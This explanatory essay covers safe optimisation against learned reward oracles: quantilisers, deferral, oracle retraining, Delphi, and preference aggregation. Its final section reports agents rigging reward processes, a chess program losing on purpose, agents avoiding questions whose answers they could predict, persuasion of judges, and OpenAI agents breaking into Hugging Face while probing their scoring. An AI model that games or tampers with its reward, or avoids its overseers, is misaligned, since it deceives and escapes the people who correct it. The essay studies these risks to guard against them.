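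Suppose the base policy wipes the shared drive one time in a million, and the oracle wrongly scores this at 20 and everything else at 0. With β at 1, exponential reweighting would wipe the drive 99.8% of the time, while the pessimistic formula would do so only about 21 times in a million. With best-of-n, the chance grows with the amount of computing the agent uses, from about 1% at 10,000 draws to about 63% at a million.

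Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method with access only to samples, their probabilities and their scores can always keep its shortfall below ¼√(C · ε²), where C is now the value for the good policy that the agent is trying to match. With a well-chosen β, their method reaches this limit up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples cannot make it do worse than guaranteed. Best-of-n can't always do as well, even with the ideal n, because its worst-case shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. When ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for their method, ignoring constant factors.

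The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. The guarantee also assumes that true rewards lie within a fixed range, so it gives little assurance about outcomes far worse than that range allows.

In experiments, pessimistic sampling limited the damage from a poor oracle, but its benefit with a good oracle was less clear. On school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the smallest of four reward models lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic sampling by 12.4%.

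Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant either, even though the pessimistic method used the best β for each task. The researchers suspect that best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Pessimism requires some information about the oracle's errors, either from disagreement or from their average size. A quantiliser gives a guarantee without that information. It ranks everything the base policy might do by score, takes the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

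The proof of its guarantee is short. The behaviours in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantiliser gives each of them the probability π₀(y)/q and gives everything else zero. No behaviour therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(y) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) · c(y) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. With q at 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million times can happen at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the oracle gives the disaster its highest score, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance what the disaster might be.

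Among all policies that make no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely, the quantiliser has the highest average score, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring behaviours to the limit before including any others. Best-of-100 satisfies the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the quantiliser averages 2.67.

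The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. Suppose the base policy imitates employees who delete something important once in every 200 tasks. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser could do so in up to half its tasks. If the employees did so once in every 50 tasks, such deletions could fill the whole top fraction, and the quantiliser might delete something important in every task.

The measure of unseen harm must also never be negative. If half of the base policy's behaviour did 100 points of unseen harm and the other half did 100 points of unseen good, the average would be zero, yet the top fraction could consist entirely of harmful behaviour.

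A quantiliser is also of little use for tasks that the base policy almost never completes. If one plan in a million works, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The developer would have to lower q to one in a million to find it reliably, and the guarantee would then allow a disaster that is one in a million under the base policy to happen every time.

Repetition weakens the protection further. An agent that runs a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The limits can also multiply across the steps of a plan. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, each of which the base policy takes independently once in 100 times. The base policy then causes the disaster once in a million times. A quantiliser that chose each step separately, with q at 0.01, could make all three steps certain, and therefore the disaster.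 If it ranked whole three-step plans instead, the risk would be at most one in 10,000, but the agent would need to generate and compare complete plans before acting.

### Asking before acting

An agent should leave some decisions to a person. Suppose a wrong action loses 100 units of utility and asking a person loses 2. An action with probability p of being wrong has an expected loss of 100p, so the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 2%.

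This rule, called deferral, depends on the agent's estimate of p. If an overconfident oracle estimates the risk at 1% when it is really 5%, the agent acts without asking, at an expected loss of 5 instead of 2. Since the agent never asks about such cases, it doesn't receive the answers that would show the estimate to be wrong.

The opposite error, overestimating the risk, does less harm. If the oracle estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 1%, the agent asks and loses 2, when acting without asking would have had an expected loss of 1. An unnecessary question wastes at most 2, while failing to ask can lose up to 98 more than asking. A developer who doubts the oracle's confidence should therefore set the threshold low. If the true risk might be five times the estimate, the agent should ask whenever the estimate is above 0.4%.

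The calculation also assumes that the person's answer is always right. If it is wrong 1% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 3, and the threshold for asking rises to 3%. Asking more often can increase the person's error rate, because people pay less attention to frequent requests, as Claude Code's users did. If the error rate rose to 3%, the agent should ask only when the risk was above 5%.

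In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether an agent can learn from a mentor without causing a catastrophe while learning. Most learning theory focuses on average performance. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps has an error rate of only 1%, but one of those mistakes could be irreversible. Plaut et al. therefore define the agent's payoff at each step as its chance of avoiding catastrophe then, and multiply the payoffs together.

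At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. It never observes the payoffs, since in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. To learn anything about cases it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, L is a constant, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. If the mentor has shown the agent what to do in a similar situation, copying that action is almost as safe as asking again.

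Plaut and colleagues prove that, with this assumption alone, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are reversible, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. A class qualifies if an adversary could force only a limited number of mistakes on the best possible learner. Richer classes also qualify if the situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases.

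An agent with a learned oracle can use distance from earlier cases to decide when to ask the mentor, without relying on the oracle's confidence. But the description of a situation must include whatever makes it dangerous. Two folders of the same size and age, last opened on the same day, may look identical to the file agent even though one belongs to an employee on leave. The agent would then wrongly apply the mentor's permission to delete the other folder to that one. The theory also uses the mentor as the standard for the agent, so an agent with a careless mentor may become just as careless.

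### Renewing the oracle

Optimisation moves the agent's behaviour away from the oracle's training data. The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the agent's current behaviour and retrain the oracle on them, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of safety training.

The bound √(C · ε²) shows why retraining the oracle helps. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the policy has moved so far that C is 100, so the average error can be as high as 1. The developer then retrains the oracle until its error on the current policy's behaviour is again 0.1. The current policy becomes the new reference point and C returns to 1, which lowers the bound to 0.1. But the policy keeps changing in response to the new scores, so the developer has to repeat the retraining.

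Since each round requires new labels and another training run, researchers have looked for ways to update the oracle without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a method called R2M in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. A reward model normally receives only the text of an answer. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing the answer, and increases their influence as training proceeds. The researchers found that these states tend to be more alike for answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels.

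After each policy update, R2M also updates the reward model. It takes several answers to the same prompt and treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It then trains the reward model on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within the group. To reduce computation, it updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states.

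R2M raised the win rate of LLaMA 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. In a summarisation task with a different policy model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The chat answers became about 8% shorter on average, so the gain there didn't come from padding. The reward model's accuracy on a set of test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

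The hidden states appear essential. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.4%, below the result without R2M. When they left out the hidden states and updated only the scoring layer on its own earlier verdicts, the win rate was 31.8%. In the summarisation task, the same change lowered the win rate to 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for an unchanging reward model. An oracle that learns from its own verdicts can therefore make the policy worse.

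R2M still takes its labels from the oracle's scores. If the oracle overrates reassuring language, the most reassuring answer may get the preferred label, and the update will then strengthen the error. Huang, Xia and colleagues argue that random noise in the scores cancels out over many examples, but a consistent bias doesn't. Their theorem compares upper bounds on the reward model's error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

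R2M was also compared with a reward model that received additional training on labelled preferences before the policy's training began. The policy trained with that reward model reached 32.2% on AlpacaEval. The additional labels didn't cover the answers the policy later produced, so the comparison doesn't show how R2M would compare with collecting new human judgements of the policy's current behaviour.

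## Whether a learned oracle is a fit source of rules

Lowering uncertain scores, searching less and asking a person can all bring an agent closer to what its oracle's judges would say, but these improvements are not evidence that the agent ought to follow those judges.

The case for following a learned oracle starts with the fact that nobody can write down every rule in advance. The people who instructed the file agent never thought of family photographs, and a longer list would have missed something else. General principles don't fill the gaps, because they conflict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. Most people can judge such a case even if they can't state a principle that covers it,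 and a model can learn from many such verdicts and extend them to new cases. Learning from verdicts also relies less on the developers' own morals, since anyone who writes principles has to decide which ones to consider. Refusing to build such models wouldn't keep moral choices away from machines either. As Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* points out, software already narrows down job applicants and helps decide who gets a loan.

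This argument depends on three assumptions: that an agent should follow people's judgements, that one score can represent many people who judge differently, and that the agent's conduct does not change the oracle or its judges. Any of these can be false even if the oracle predicts its judges perfectly.

### What Delphi learned

Delphi, the Allen Institute's moral oracle, is a prominent test of the idea. Its design follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to show many people many moral cases and look for patterns in their verdicts. The researchers gathered 1.7 million crowdworker judgements from existing datasets. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, they left these judgements unchanged. They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on them, choosing one that already did well at common-sense questions because judging whether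 a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity.

Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong". Killing a bear to save a child is "okay", but killing one to please a child is wrong. On unseen cases from the collection it was trained on, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8%, against 79.5% for GPT-4. The older GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, so part of Delphi's lead may come from familiarity with how the collection words its verdicts. The 92.8% also appears to come from a fairly lenient test, in which three crowdworkers voted on whether each of 1,000 verdicts was plausible.

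A test of Delphi for bias combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements, but 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect how the world is more than how the crowdworkers think it should be. An agent that consults Delphi about an action could not tell which of the two an answer reflected.

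Visitors to the website found worse verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and that people easily got racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The site added a disclaimer within days. These visitors were searching for bad verdicts, much as an agent searches for high scores, so the verdicts they found are better evidence of how Delphi would work for an agent than the 92.8% figure is.

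### Whether the crowd has authority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to make ethical judgments, however accurate the models are. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes close because the ox has a weight and the errors tend to cancel. They argue that morality has no such measurable answer. In parts of Europe a majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and a model that learned to predict that majority's judgments perfectly could reproduce those views.

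Jiang's team had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a verdict of "it's wrong" on a new situation is a prescription, whatever its makers intend. This matters for the data because conflicting judgements belong in a survey of opinion but can't all serve as instructions. Some of the judgements also aren't moral. For example, Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which is advice about health.

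Their deepest objection concerns how moral views change. Slavery lost its wide public support because people argued against it. A model of present opinion gives a dissenter nobody to argue with and no reasons to dispute. It also makes it unclear who is responsible, since the crowdworkers never saw the case, the developers never judged it, and the model can't be held responsible. The employee whose photographs were deleted has this complaint, and it would stand even if most of her colleagues agreed with the deletion.

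Jiang and colleagues answer their critics in general terms. They say that they published the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, that most of the judges were educated white Americans, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions with authority. They also cite research that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. Their main answer comes from Rawls, who later held that ethics has to use principles and judgements to correct each other.

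They tried this in two ways. First, they collected new judgements on 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the model. Rejections of human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined Delphi's verdicts on a situation, its parts and its paraphrases with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and used a program to find the verdict that left the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative queries from the website and fell by 2.0% on ordinary cases. The program also shows which judgements led to the verdict, so someone who disagrees can dispute them.

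This reply shows that developers can correct some of a crowd's prejudices. It doesn't give the crowd authority, because the corrections come from the people who chose which queries to relabel and which ten rules to add. Their choices need a separate justification, which an accuracy score can't provide.

But Talat and colleagues go too far when they call such models unsafe at any accuracy. An agent can benefit from a forecast of who will object without treating the oracle as a moral authority. If an oracle predicts that most employees would be upset to lose their photographs, the file agent has good reason to stop and ask, even if majorities are often wrong. Their objection is much stronger when the oracle predicts approval, because the agent would then go ahead on the grounds that most people wouldn't mind. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines that are safe without any model of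 morality, as a seat belt is. For the file agent, the equivalent could be a drive that keeps every deleted file for a month. This would protect the photographs better than any oracle, but it wouldn't help with a client list that the agent had emailed to a contractor.

### Standards agreed for a role

A developer could ask people about things other than their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They reject preferences as the target because people construct them from values, norms and circumstances. Someone may have no settled preference between two very different goods, or may have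 learned to want little because little was available.

They add that developers already rely on standards without admitting it. People who rate chatbots usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves, so each comparison is evidence about a standard. If this is right, the wording of a query matters a lot. Employees asked which action they would prefer might vote to delete a colleague's photographs because they need the disk space. The same employees might give the opposite answer if asked what a trustworthy administrator would do.

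Standards can also give some people more say than others. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers favours the model, but a negotiated standard might give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, a firm might let the owner of a folder overrule any number of colleagues.

The best defence of preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which require consistent choices between risky options. Suppose also that everyone agrees about the probabilities, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility for an outcome x must be

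U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ a fixed weight. A system with any other goal must break the axioms or sometimes turn down an option that everybody prefers. That is an awkward result for anyone who wants to replace preferences with standards. A copyright veto, for example, might block a deal that the holders themselves would have welcomed, unless they could waive it.

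The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely. The theorem also assumes that each person can rank every pair of outcomes, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people willingly trade off one value against another.

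People who try to negotiate standards may never agree on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the norms people *would* agree on, but someone has to predict that agreement, and a model that does so is another learned oracle. Their better answer is that people can agree on a few limits much more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. A firm's staff could agree that nobody's personal files should be removed without notice while disagreeing about almost everything else on the drive. This is a reason to take prohibitions from agreed standards and use preference scores to choose among the remaining actions.

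### One score for many judges

Harsanyi's sum depends on how strongly each person feels, but a comparison records only which option a person chose. This becomes a problem when the judges differ in ways that aren't recorded in the oracle's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from that input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received, or a passing mood.

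Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and the two possible answers have the following values.

| Users | Share | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 0 | 1 |
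| Low income | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Average | | 4 | 0.8 |

On average, the answer with the grant is worth five times as much. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out. The Bradley–Terry model then scores leaving it out higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This difference depends on how often each answer is chosen, not on how much the choice matters to the people choosing. It would still be 1.39 if the grant were worth only 2 to the students who need it, although the average would then favour leaving it out, by 0.8 to 0.4. It would also be 1.39 if all users were alike and each chose the answer without the grant four times in five.

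An ensemble of oracles wouldn't reveal the problem, since every member would arrive at about 1.39.

With more than two options, the fitted scores have another odd property. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the developer compares all pairs equally often, the model ranks options by how often each one wins on average, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Suppose the file agent can archive a folder, ask its owner first, or wait a month. Six of ten raters rank these archive, ask, wait, and the other four rank them ask, wait, archive.

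| Action | Share preferring it to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 60% over asking, 60% over waiting | 60% |
| Ask | 40% over archiving, 100% over waiting | 70% |
| Wait | 40% over archiving, 0% over asking | 20% |

The oracle gives asking the highest score, although most raters would rather archive. If the developer had not included waiting as an option, archiving would have scored highest. The agent's action can therefore depend on an option it was never going to choose.

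The rule also rewards dishonest raters. If the six who favour archiving pretend to rank asking last, asking's average falls to 40% and archiving wins with 60%. Employees who rate actions for an agent that manages their own files have a stake in the result, whereas raters in ordinary data collection may not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the scores usually still rank options by their average value. The ranking can go wrong when an option matters far more to some people than to others, as the grant does. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. Ratings on a common scale would make this possible, because a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns their average. But people would have to use the scale in the same way, and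 anyone who exaggerated would gain influence.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of values for each option instead of one score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which half a comparison came from. They then gave the model prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

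| Model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, cautious value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution in the last two rows gives a probability to each of several fixed values. Merging the two kinds of judgement let helpfulness outweigh harm in a quarter of the cases. Using the average of the predicted distribution did slightly worse than using the ordinary score. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution improved the results, because an answer then lost if some of the judgements behind it would have been very unfavourable. The model's predictions could also reveal that information was missing. In a version that predicts a mean and a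 variance, the text of the answer explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together.

More comparisons wouldn't narrow these distributions, because the disagreement is real. The cautious value therefore suits prohibitions, where one group's strong objection should count. But it can only flag disagreement. The model learns from choices alone, so it can't distinguish a student who would lose a place at college from one who is mildly annoyed. A developer who needs this information has to ask people or record which group each judge belongs to.

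### When the agent changes its judges

So far the agent has only read the oracle's scores, but an agent that acts in the same world as its oracle can also affect future scores. Tampering means changing the oracle's machinery, such as its parameters, its stored answers or the records it reads. Persuasion means changing what the judges believe or want instead. Influence covers both, as well as milder tactics such as choosing which judge to ask.

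An agent can influence the oracle more easily if it knows how the scoring works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out what it would take to rule influence out. They consider an agent that learns its reward while also trying to earn it. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen, R a possible reward function, and μ a possible state of the world. The learning process is uninfluenceable if

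P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. In words, the world already settles which reward is right, and the agent's actions can only help it find out. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. This means that the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over all the possibilities, is the same whatever the agent does.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is the easier way to earn reward, and it is worth 10 points, compared with 1 for becoming a doctor.

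- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, asking either one reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". The process is unriggable, but the answer can still depend on whom the child asks.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

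A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the remaining 10 − 1 = 9 points are more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father.

Being unriggable isn't enough either. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that losing is rewarded instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

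In one experiment, agents were trained in a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with the riggable process avoided them. Until it asked, it counted each career as equally likely to be right, so it valued going straight for the money at 4.9 points. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. The file agent could avoid asking for the same reason. If it treats a folder as possibly free to delete until somebody objects, and can predict that the owner would object, it scores better by not writing to her. A rule that the agent should ask when unsure won't help if the agent gains from leaving the question unanswered.

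Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what the agent would have learned had it followed a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had turned it on, because its own note is no evidence of that. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, and the agents with this definition directly pursued whatever she would have said.

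The drawback of an unriggable learning process is that developers must settle a great deal in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Retraining the oracle on the agent's latest behaviour is one such modification. The danger is smaller if developers freeze the oracle while the policy trains and update it only between rounds, because nothing in a round then rewards the policy for changing the next oracle. An agent that learns continuously on the job does not have this separation between policy training and oracle updates.

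Persuasion is harder to rule out than tampering, since people's preferences can't be held fixed between rounds. Suppose that 70 of a firm's 100 employees object to the deletion of old folders. The file agent sends everyone a cheerful monthly note about the clutter it has cleared, and a year later only 30 object. An oracle retrained on their answers would predict them correctly and be well calibrated, so the usual tests would show no fault. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences can't show whether a system respects people or gets its way by shaping what they want. The employees may have learned that the firm keeps backups, or they may just have got used to losing things. Deciding which of these changes should count requires a standard that the oracle's training comparisons don't contain.

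Forbidding all change would be no better, because Talat and colleagues insist that moral views have to stay open to argument. The counterfactual definition allows for this in principle, since people would have kept arguing if nobody had turned the agent on, but nobody can observe what they would have concluded. A developer could approximate it by collecting some judgements from people who have had no contact with the agent, such as staff at an office it doesn't serve. If their answers drift from those of the people it serves, the agent may be the cause. This works only while such people exist, and their number falls as the agent is used more widely.
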